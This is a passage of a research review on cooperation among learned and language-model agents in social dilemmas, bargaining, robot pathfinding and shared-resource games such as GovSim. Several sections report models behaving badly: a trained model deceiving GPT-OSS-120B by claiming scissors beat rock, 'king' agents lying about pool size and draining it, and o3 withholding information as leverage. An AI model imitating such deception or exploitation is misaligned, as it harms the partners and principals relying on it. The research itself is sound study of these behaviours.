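| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In HarvestPatch, the most altruistic population had the highest total reward, but a few agents received most of it. Even if every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to collect them, and training led most agents to serve the group while a few collected the reward. In Cleanup, the mixed population with a mean of 75° had more than three times the total reward of the fully altruistic population and divided it much more equally.

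McKee and colleagues attribute the mixed populations' success to their diversity. In both games, the median agent earned more on average in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the advantage could come from the angle rather than the mixture. At 45°, where they trained both, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. The results are weaker evidence that a group needs varied preferences than that strong concern for others can outperform total concern.

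### How much sharing is enough

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level, the smallest weight on the group's total that makes the best outcome stable, can be calculated exactly only for games simple enough to analyse on paper. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated a similar threshold by training agents. (A Markov social dilemma is one that unfolds over many steps, with each action changing the situation that agents face next.) Their agents keep a share *s* of their own reward and exchange the rest:

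reward after exchange = *s* × own reward + (1 − *s*) × others' average reward

With seven agents, *s* = 1/7 gives each agent an equal share of the total reward, which is called a team reward. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which the agents still achieve the best group result they can reach with this method.

Willis and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They trained one agent alone, then added others until there were seven, each pursuing its own reward. In Commons Harvest, a game much like HarvestPatch, groups of up to four looked after the apples, but larger groups stripped the patches. The researchers then lowered *s* in steps, training for 9,000 games at each, to see when the selfish agents would change their behaviour. They repeated the process five times. The table shows the average total at several steps, with each *s* converted to the altruism weight used earlier.

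| *s* | Altruism weight α | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated threshold lies between α = 0.33 and α = 0.40 in Commons Harvest, and between 0.40 and 0.50 in Clean Up. In both games the average was highest at the threshold, though the differences from higher levels of sharing are small enough to be chance. But when the researchers trained new agents without first making them selfish, the threshold weight again did better than a team reward. They suggest that agents with a larger stake in their own results learn more easily which of their actions matter and are less likely to become lazy.

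The threshold also depends on where agents start. The new agents learned to cooperate at a slightly lower altruism weight too, although more slowly. Breaking a group's selfish habits apparently takes more concern for others than preventing them.

In theory, no altruism weight below 1 makes the exact best use of a commons stable. Willis and colleagues found a much lower threshold because their target was the best total that training could reach, which was well below the best possible. A single agent with the map to itself collected more apples than seven agents with a team reward, so all seven would have been better off if six had stood aside and let one harvest. Sharing the reward removed the reason to overharvest, but the agents still got in each other's way.

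In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1 point, or green ones, which divide 2 points among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green benefits later when the others eat the new ones. Green is therefore the better choice even for a selfish agent, although red gives it more points immediately. Agents learned this if they began in small groups, where each share of a green mushroom is larger. When they began in a group of five, they ate almost nothing but red. They had not learned the consequences of their choices, and making them care more about each other did not change that.

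When agents act for principals, it matters whether the rewards they exchange are real payments or only a training device. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean full time and harvested no apples, but it still earned reward from its share of everyone else's harvest. If the shares existed only during training, its principal would receive nothing for the work.

### Concern that depends on the partner

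In all these methods, an agent's concern for a partner stays the same however the partner behaves. Opponent shaping trains agents to take account of how their partners learn. LOLA, which Stastny and colleagues tested in bargaining problems, was an early example. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler method that needs less computation.

The method uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turns out for an agent than its average result in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

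adjusted advantage = own advantage now + *k* × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

Here *k* is a positive number, and recent events count more in the sum. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and an agent can give up a slot, losing 1 point while its partner gains 2. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1, so training makes the agent more likely to concede. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, and training makes it less likely to concede. The agent effectively has an altruism weight that rises when the interaction has gone well and becomes negative when it has gone badly.

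The formula is based on the idea that a partner who gets a good result now becomes more likely to repeat what it did earlier. An agent therefore has a selfish reason to reward its partner if it benefited from those earlier actions, and a reason not to if they harmed it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move.

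They also tested the method in Commons Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two agents that exploited them. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter baseline scores 1, the best of ten trained agents averaged 1.63. It did better than every other agent in the comparison, including ones trained on summed rewards, and kept more apple patches alive for longer.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth ten points to the agent with the winning hand and one point to the other. The agents exchange messages, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins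 in proportion to their requests. The best policy for the pair is to be honest about their hands and let the winner have all the coins, which gives each agent an average of 50 points a round.

The researchers compared three ways of training the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows what the agent in each row earned per round with the partner in each column.

| Agent | Selfish partner | Summed-reward partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
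|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed rewards | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did almost perfectly when they played each other, but against a selfish agent they earned only 17.5 points while it earned 50.6. The selfish agents had learned to report their hands honestly and still ask for all the coins. The Advantage Alignment agents lost little against selfish agents, but left about a sixth of the possible total unclaimed when they played each other.

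The most prosocial training, summed rewards, is therefore best for a company that runs both agents. It is never the best choice for a principal who can't choose which of the three agents its own will meet, because another agent earns more against each of them. If most partners use Advantage Alignment, a principal does best to use it too. If most partners are selfish or unconditionally generous, a selfish agent earns slightly more than the alternatives.

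Reciprocity may not be the only reason for the method's success. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of it to a strong initial bias towards cooperation in the training formula. In that paper's simulation of climate investment, the trained agents shared the cost of reducing climate risk and invested just enough when the risk rose. Ordinary learners did not coordinate and invested too much, so the agents that cooperated better contributed less.

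### Learned and written rules in the same game

Piche and colleagues also compared learned agents with hand-written ones in a simpler game, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls and know what each item is worth to the other. The hand-written cooperator asks for all the items worth more to it than to its partner, none of those worth more to its partner, and half of the rest. The hand-written defector always asks for everything.

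Two hand-written cooperators get the highest possible total, since every item goes to whoever values it more. Two Advantage Alignment agents reached about 86 percent of that total. Against a hand-written defector, a hand-written cooperator earned only 68.3 points to the defector's 141.7. An Advantage Alignment agent did better against the same defector, earning 82.0 points to the defector's 86.5. It also took advantage of the hand-written cooperator, earning 134 points to the cooperator's 102.7.

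This shows that responding to a partner helps, but not that an agent has to learn to do it. A version of tit-for-tat for this game would take only a few lines of code, but the researchers did not test one. They did instruct an untrained language model to use such a strategy. It behaved roughly as instructed in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### Robots that break ties considerately

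A closer comparison comes from warehouses, where a planner may have to move thousands of robots without collisions. Okumura and Nagai (2025), in *Lightweight and Effective Preference Construction in PIBT for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, tested a written rule and a learned estimate in the same planner. PIBT, short for Priority Inheritance with Backtracking, plans one step at a time on a grid:

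1. The robot with the highest priority picks the neighbouring cell closest to its goal.
2. If another robot is in that cell, it inherits the priority and has to pick its own next cell.
3. If that robot has nowhere to go, the one that wanted its cell tries its next choice.

When two cells are equally close to a robot's goal, as often happens, the original version chooses between them at random. Okumura and Nagai made the robot consider other robots when choosing. This is a value-ordering heuristic like those Jung and colleagues wrote for their negotiating agents, but it only breaks ties, so a robot acts as if its altruism weight were barely above zero and never gives up a step towards its own goal to help another robot.

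The written rule uses a number called hindrance. For each cell it could move to, a robot counts the adjacent robots that would probably want to pass through that cell next, then picks the cell with the lowest count. In one example, a robot has to make way for another and can step either further along the other's path or off to the side. Stepping aside keeps it out of the other robot's way and also gets it to its own goal sooner, in three steps instead of at least five, because a robot that stays on the path has to dodge again.

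The learned estimate uses regret, the extra distance that a robot's choice imposes on the robots it pushes aside. The planner works out the same step several times, usually three, and records the regret that follows each choice. After each run, it updates its estimate:

new estimate = 0.1 × old estimate + 0.9 × latest regret

If a choice causes 2 steps of regret in the first run and none in the second, its estimate goes from 0 to 1.8 and then to 0.18. The planner discards these estimates and starts again after each step, so this learning is much more limited than training a neural network.

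With 400 robots on a small map and a stream of new destinations, the written rule increased deliveries by at least 40 percent, while the learned estimate gave a small but steady improvement. When each robot had only one destination, the written rule produced shorter journeys in the warehouse, but the learned estimate produced shorter ones in a sorting centre with regularly spaced obstacles. Using hindrance first and regret to break remaining ties cut total travel time by about 20 percent in the warehouse with 4,000 robots.

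The written rule's advantage was clearest on a grid of 2,304 cells with a robot in every cell, where robots can move only by rotating in loops. The rule solved every test within a second, while random tie-breaking solved none. The learned estimate also failed with ten runs per step. With 20 or 30 runs, it solved every test but took about four to six seconds.

Regret covers only the robots that a choice pushes aside, much as Jung and colleagues' "low" ordering covers only the neighbours that have to adapt. Hindrance covers every adjacent robot. The wider measure usually did better here, but the narrower one did better in their simulations. This difference fits their later finding that no ordering is best for every problem, though success is measured by travel here and by cycles of negotiation in their work.

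### Bargaining with chips

The agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) have to persuade each other, whereas the robots have a common planner that imposes a solution. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for every other colour. Players take turns proposing trades, three times each, and the other two accept or refuse. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

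The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then gave the same starting positions to language models and to an agent they had programmed for the task. This Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming others will accept anything that leaves them better off. After each response, it removes the values that the response rules out. Each game included either only people or only one kind of agent.

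Qian and colleagues compared the group's gains with the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent of that maximum, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o reached 62 percent and people 59 percent. The language models were the most accommodating, making modest proposals that gave their partners a good share and were usually accepted. People proposed balanced trades, which other players refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for much more than they offered, and other players often refused, but their groups gained the most.

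Hard bargaining can help the group in this game. Suppose one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90. If the second player buys one blue chip for one green, the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer 40. If the buyer asks for two blue chips instead, the seller still gains 10 cents and the buyer gains $1.30. The group gains 70 cents for each blue chip that moves to the buyer, whatever the price, so the second trade doubles the group's total gain. It also leaves the buyer with more green chips for later trades.

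The Bayesian agents had other advantages, however. They could calculate what their partners were likely to want, and their partners accepted any trade that left them better off, whereas a person might refuse the demanding offer as unfair. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their results do not show how the Bayesian agent would do with people, or whether a more accommodating agent that calculated equally well would do even better.

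The language models in the study date from 2024. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about dividing items, negotiating treaties and setting budgets. As models became more capable, pairs wasted less of the possible gain, but stronger models also took more from weaker ones. The concessions that GPT-4o made to its own copies may therefore be weak evidence of how a newer model would treat a weaker partner.

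Researchers can compare mixed groups using a meta-game, in which each principal's move is to choose an agent. They measure how each agent does with every other and look for equilibria in the principals' choices. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to study how language models divide items that they value differently. The Trust-and-Split table is a small meta-game. Neither principal gains by switching if both use selfish agents or if both use Advantage Alignment. If both use summed rewards, either could gain a little by switching to a selfish agent.

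*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes three simple hand-written agents in its meta-game alongside learned bargainers. The "tough" agent never accepts an offer and always proposes what is best for itself, the "soft" agent accepts everything, and the "uniform" agent chooses at random. Two tough agents can never make a deal, and a soft agent gives a tough one whatever it asks for. The hand-written agents negotiate poorly, but they are useful tests because they expose weaknesses that may never show when a learned agent plays with copies of itself.

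### Guarantees, inspection and unfamiliar partners

Guarantees are easier to make for hand-written rules than for learned ones. Okumura and Nagai's two methods only change the order in which robots consider equally good moves, so a planner that could always find a solution, given enough time, still can. The guarantee also holds for the learned estimate, because a written algorithm limits what the estimate can affect. A designer can therefore use learning and still keep some of the safety of a written rule by letting the learned part choose only among acceptable options.

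Duque and colleagues prove a weaker result, that Advantage Alignment does not move agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. This includes bad equilibria, such as two agents that always defect. In practice, two of Piche and colleagues' eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour. When they used the same settings to train a different language model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. A developer would have to test each trained agent separately, since the method's success in one run does not ensure success in the next.

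Written rules are also easier to inspect, but reading a rule does not necessarily show how it will work in a group. Hindrance takes only five lines of pseudocode, and it is easy to see that it looks one step ahead and ignores distant robots. Yet Jung and colleagues could not explain why their most considerate strategy was slower than others, although they had written all sixteen. With learned agents, researchers have to infer the rule from behaviour. Willis and colleagues did this by putting different numbers of cooperators and defectors together and measuring what each earned. They found that Externality Mushrooms was not a real dilemma, which had not been obvious from the game's rules.

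Learned agents adapt more easily to a new task. Qian and colleagues had to design their Bayesian agent around the rules of the chip game, while the language models needed little more than the instructions written for people. But Okumura and Nagai point out that neural networks take a lot of preparation and are slow compared with PIBT, which can plan a step for thousands of robots in under a millisecond.

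A hand-written cooperator has no defence against a partner that its author did not foresee, and a learned one may have none against a partner that it never met in training. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes training with varied partners as a promising remedy. Language models have broader training, but this didn't protect GPT-OSS-120B when Piche and colleagues trained a much smaller model against it in Trust-and-Split, rewarding the small model only for its own points. The small model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning effort, accepted the claim.

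When a new selfish learner practised against an Advantage Alignment agent instead, it learned to cooperate, because the agent punished greed and cooperating earned the learner the most reward. But the Advantage Alignment agent was trained using its partner's rewards as well as its own. Few developers will have that information, because companies that keep their aims private would not share it. Piche and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment agents only with partners from the matching training run, so their tests do not show whether agents from different developers would cooperate. Duque and colleagues paired agents from different runs in their own division game, and those agents cooperated, but they all came from the same laboratory and were trained with the same method. Stastny and colleagues' bargainers, by contrast, failed when their developers had chosen different ideas of what was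 fair.

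## Laboratory experiments: language models sharing a limited pool

A company that deploys a language model seldom trains it for one particular shared resource. It gives the model an instruction such as "keep our service running", and the model has to work out how much restraint that requires. Researchers have used common-pool games to study what models do in this position. In these games, agents draw on a stock that grows back if they leave enough of it.

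### A lake with a hundred tons of fish

Most of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The agents see each other's catches and can discuss them.
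3. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses and nobody can fish again.
4. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

Suppose each agent catches 12 tons in the first month. Together they take 60 tons, leaving 40, which grow to 80. If they do the same in the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month they want 60 tons but find only 40, so they take everything and the stock collapses.

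| Monthly catch per agent | What happens to the stock | Group's catch in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tons | Returns to 100 every month | 360 tons |
| 10 tons | Returns to 100 every month | 600 tons |
| 12 tons | Collapses in the third month | 160 tons |
| 20 tons | Collapses in the first month | 100 tons |

Agents that catch 6 tons instead of 10 end up with less fish without benefiting the lake, because it can't hold the extra fish.

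This is a mixed-motive setting. If one agent takes 15 tons while the others take 10, the stock recovers only to 90, and the group has to catch 10 tons less the next month to bring it back to 100. If all five share that cut equally, the greedy agent ends up 3 tons ahead and the group 5 tons behind. An altruism weight of 3/8 would deter it, according to the threshold formula from the theory of altruism. But even a wholly selfish agent has reason to keep the lake from collapsing, since 10 tons a month for a year is worth far more than 20 tons once.

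### What newer models have changed

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two other versions with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the stock going for all 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. Most of the others never did. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to a settled group of GPT-4o agents, the figure fell to 33 percent and the average catch almost halved.

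Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21 percent. Giving an agent a "universalization" hint also helped the stock last longer. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes this hint as a statement of what would happen to the resource if every agent took as much as that agent is about to take. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they did not work out the long-term effects of their catches.

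Later models do better. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the original results and found that models trained to reason outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on the prompt spelling out the limits. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round in the same way. Five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going for 12 rounds in every run, without any conversation between agents. The exception, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs.

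So the finding that only the strongest models can sustain a pool, and only about half the time, no longer holds. But GPT-4o sustained the pool 53 percent of the time in GovSim and 100 percent of the time in Borah's game, so the change of game must account for some of the improvement. Borah's agents each receive an equal share of the value of whatever stays in the pool, which rewards restraint immediately, while the fishers in GovSim have to wait for the benefit.

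### One agent with the power to take everything

Borah then gave one of the four agents more power. A "boss" moves after the others and sees what they took, but has the same $30 limit as they have. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In another version, the king tells the others how large the pool is, and may lie. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

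| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Emptying the pool is usually bad for the king too, so selfishness alone doesn't explain why kings did it. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the other three take $15 each. A king that also takes $15 earns 20 points, and the pool recovers, so it can earn 240 points over 12 rounds. A king that takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A selfish king that planned ahead would therefore take $15 each round until the last, then take everything. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, the successful GPT-4o and o3 kings similarly took very little in the early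 rounds and a large share only in the last.

GPT-4o mini failed even though it could do the arithmetic. It chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but as king it took 96 percent of what was left, and the pool collapsed after one round.

### An energy reserve and a planner's optimum

A clearer way to separate selfishness from poor planning is to calculate what selfish agents would do if they planned well. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, did this for four households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has 7.25 left over from the day, so the four together need 11 kWh a round from the reserve. The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts half full, and regrows according to

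regrowth = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/60)

where *S* is its current level and *r* is a growth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full. (Heavy use can also reduce its capacity.) By changing *r*, the researchers set the maximum regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round. Even in the harshest case the shortage is only 1.83 kWh, which the households could roughly cover if each switched off half a kilowatt-hour of its demand.

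Each run lasted 24 rounds and had four copies of one model, which couldn't communicate with each other. Each agent's instructions were to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. They included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no request to cooperate. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, from 0 if the reserve never fell below it to 1 if it was always empty.

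| | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Planner for the whole group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish and patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish and less patient | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The last three rows are calculations. The planner picks one policy for all four households to maximise their total benefit, while the selfish households each maximise their own. The planner and the patient households value each round at 95 percent of the one before it, and the less patient households value it at 90 percent.

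Patient households preserve the reserve even if they care nothing for each other. The models drained it much as impatient households would, and in the harshest condition 29 of 30 runs left it effectively empty at some point. More concern for the other households might have helped, but more concern for their own later supply would have been enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce this pattern. Their benchmarks are also simplified, because the calculated households follow fixed policies with no final round. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

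Foresight is not enough to save a group when the resource can't support everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five GovSim agents write and vote on their own laws. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the survival rate of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. When the catch could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents drafted but voted down laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members.

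### Groups of hundreds

Many more than four or five assistants might share an online service. Asking a model for every decision in a large group is expensive, so for *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. The code plays the game, and a developer can read it beforehand, as with a hand-written rule. The prompts asked for either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini together wrote 9,216 strategies, which played in groups of 4 to 256.

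In the common-pool game, each agent takes either its full share of the stock or half that share. The stock recovers completely if everyone takes half, and is gone after one round if everyone takes a full share. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well together in groups of every size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but a group of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare, even though every agent had a collective prompt. A developer who had tested Gemini's strategies only in small groups would have missed this.

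The researchers also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users with better results. In common-pool groups of four, 56 percent of users ended up with collective agents, and welfare was 91 percent of the maximum. In groups of 64, the figures were 19 percent and 15 percent. A likely reason is that a group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective agents, and their good results lead other users to switch to collective agents. This almost never happens in a group of 64, so users mostly see selfish agents doing better than collective agents in the same group.

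Overuse is therefore the most common failure in these pools. It also happens outside the laboratory, where agents at work have flooded a shared job queue. But the games make overuse easier to notice than underuse, because a few rounds of greedy harvesting can destroy the stock permanently, while agents that take too little lose some of the harvest and can take more the next month.

### Restraint that goes too far

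Taking too little is more serious if agents need the resource to survive. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a fishing game in which each of ten villagers has to eat a fixed amount every day. The run ends if a villager runs out of savings and starves, or if the fish stock collapses. The stock regrows by a rule like the energy reserve's, so a full lake produces no new fish.

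The researchers first tested simple rule-based agents. When the lake regrew slowly, all-altruist groups lasted longest because they preserved the stock. When it regrew quickly, mixed groups did best, and all-selfish groups outlasted all-altruist groups, in which some agents starved even though the fish stock was healthy. Gupta and colleagues attribute the mixed groups' success to their greater variety, which let agents find a good level of fishing sooner by copying successful neighbours. Altruists and selfish agents also differed in how often they punished others, so the amount they fished may not explain the whole difference.

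Language models then made the villagers' decisions. Each agent started with a personal norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for selfish agents. The prompts did not explain how the lake worked. In every round, the agents chose how hard to fish, could punish one another, and voted on a community policy. Each run lasted at most 50 rounds.

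When the resource regrew slowly, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer in altruistic groups, while smaller models collapsed early regardless of their norms. When it regrew quickly, the smaller models often lasted longer in selfish groups, and altruists sometimes starved. Mixed groups had no consistent advantage, perhaps because language-model agents did not copy each other's strategies directly and stayed closer to their starting norms.

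The policies that the agents proposed show how caution can persist. GPT-4o's villagers gradually lowered their recommended effort from full to 0.6 "or lower" and left it there. They lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's villagers settled on 0.6 sooner. Around round 40 they cautiously raised it, and many of their runs reached the 50-round limit. Gupta and colleagues link the difference to DeepSeek-R1's greater readiness to try other levels of fishing. (Its villagers also proposed a common fund for those close to starving, but the game gave them no way to share their catch.)

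Too much cooperation can also be wasteful without anyone starving. In another game that Willis and colleagues tested, each agent either keeps a point or contributes it to prevent a disaster. If at least half contribute, everyone gets 2 points. The totals for 64 agents are:

| Agents that contribute | Group total |
|---|---|
| 31 | 33 |
| 32 | 160 |
| 64 | 128 |

Groups in which every agent had a collective prompt contributed too much, and the models did best when about half the agents had one. Still, the group loses a fifth of the best total if everyone contributes, but almost four fifths if it is one contributor short, so agents that can't communicate have good reason to risk contributing too much rather than too little.

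Whether an unused part of a pool is wasted depends on what it is worth. An idle hour on a shared machine is usually worth nothing to anyone, but in Borah's game with equal agents, money left in the pool also added to earnings, and taking nothing would have earned the most. GPT-4o took only 81 percent of the sustainable amount, and its groups earned 1,052 points on average. GPT-5, o3 and Llama took all they sustainably could and earned between 920 and 929.

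### Prompts and models

A model can appear much more or less cooperative depending on what the experimenters tell it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for network capacity. Each pays its bid and gets a share of the capacity in proportion to that bid. If two agents each value the full capacity at 2 points, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9.

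Agents based on Google's Gemini Pro lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result, so they cooperated more than they would in equilibrium. But their prompt explained the benefit of low bids and suggested that they signal cooperation with a low bid, match a partner that did the same and punish one that exploited them. When the prompt told agents to maximise only their earnings in the current round, they bid the equilibrium amounts. When it told them to maximise their total over many rounds but gave no hint, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on how they happened to start. The experiment shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would choose one.

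Yao and colleagues also studied a related game about production quantities, where they estimated how much weight the agents put on each other's results, on the same scale as α. The weight rose from 0 to 1 in five rounds as two agents took turns making concessions. It fell to 0 after the experimenters made one partner break the arrangement, and recovered when that partner backed down. It also fell to 0 in the last round. Cooperation failed when the agents saw only the group's combined choices, or when they valued the resource very differently. The agents' concern for a partner was therefore conditional, like that of agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

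The network game also raises the question of who belongs to the group. The agents use all the network's capacity whether they bid high or low, so lower bids don't increase the traffic it carries. In the two-agent example, the agents' extra earnings come entirely from the operator that collects the bids, and the operator might reasonably call their cooperation collusion.

The choice of model can matter more than the attitude the prompt assigns. In Gupta and colleagues' fast-growing lake, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, and the mix of altruists and selfish agents accounted for 2 percent. Most of the experiments use copies of a single model, so they provide little evidence about what happens when models that settled on different policies, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, share a lake.

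### Help that costs nothing

A fisher that holds back gives up some of its catch. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether models help each other when helping requires no such sacrifice. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and always have two tasks to complete. Each task requires four pieces, many of which other agents hold. An agent can ask for a piece, and the holder can send a copy and keep its own. A public directory lists who has what, sending messages carries no penalty, and every agent is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The agents therefore have a common interest, and their best policy is simple: ask for what they need, send what others ask for, and submit each task when it is ready.

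A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 percent as many, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, at 79 percent. More capable models did not consistently do better or worse than less capable ones.

A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to help or that they played badly. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent every useful request automatically, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows scores as a percentage of the program's result.

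| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |

The o3 agents could clearly ask for information and submit tasks, since they did almost perfectly when the answers came automatically, but they were weak at answering other agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at getting and using what it needed.

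The agents' private notes support this reading for o3. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39 percent of o3's notes, and one note called a piece "a great bargaining chip". They found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Nothing in the game could be bought or sold, so o3's bargaining served no purpose.

The evidence for o3-mini is less clear. In the normal game it answered 95 percent of requests, so it didn't seem unwilling to help, yet its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when the requests became automatic. The automatic system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and the volume of requests may have contributed to the drop. The o3 model withheld help, but in the normal game it also submitted only 45 percent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, which hurt its own results as well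 as the group's.

Small changes to the game made a large difference to some models. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, almost tripled o3's output. Spelling out the three-part policy raised o3's output by 83 percent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the bonus. It also did 15 percent worse when the researchers hid information about the other agents' revenue, although hiding it helped o3 and o3-mini. A team's designer would therefore need to know why its agents fail before choosing a remedy. If the agents have a common goal, telling them to "send what others ask for" is also safer than telling them to "cooperate".

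### From games to scientific work

Games would be more useful to a designer if they predicted how well a team does real work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models (which anyone can download) in six games, then had the same models analyse data and write scientific reports in teams. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence and drew on one shared budget for their computation. A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

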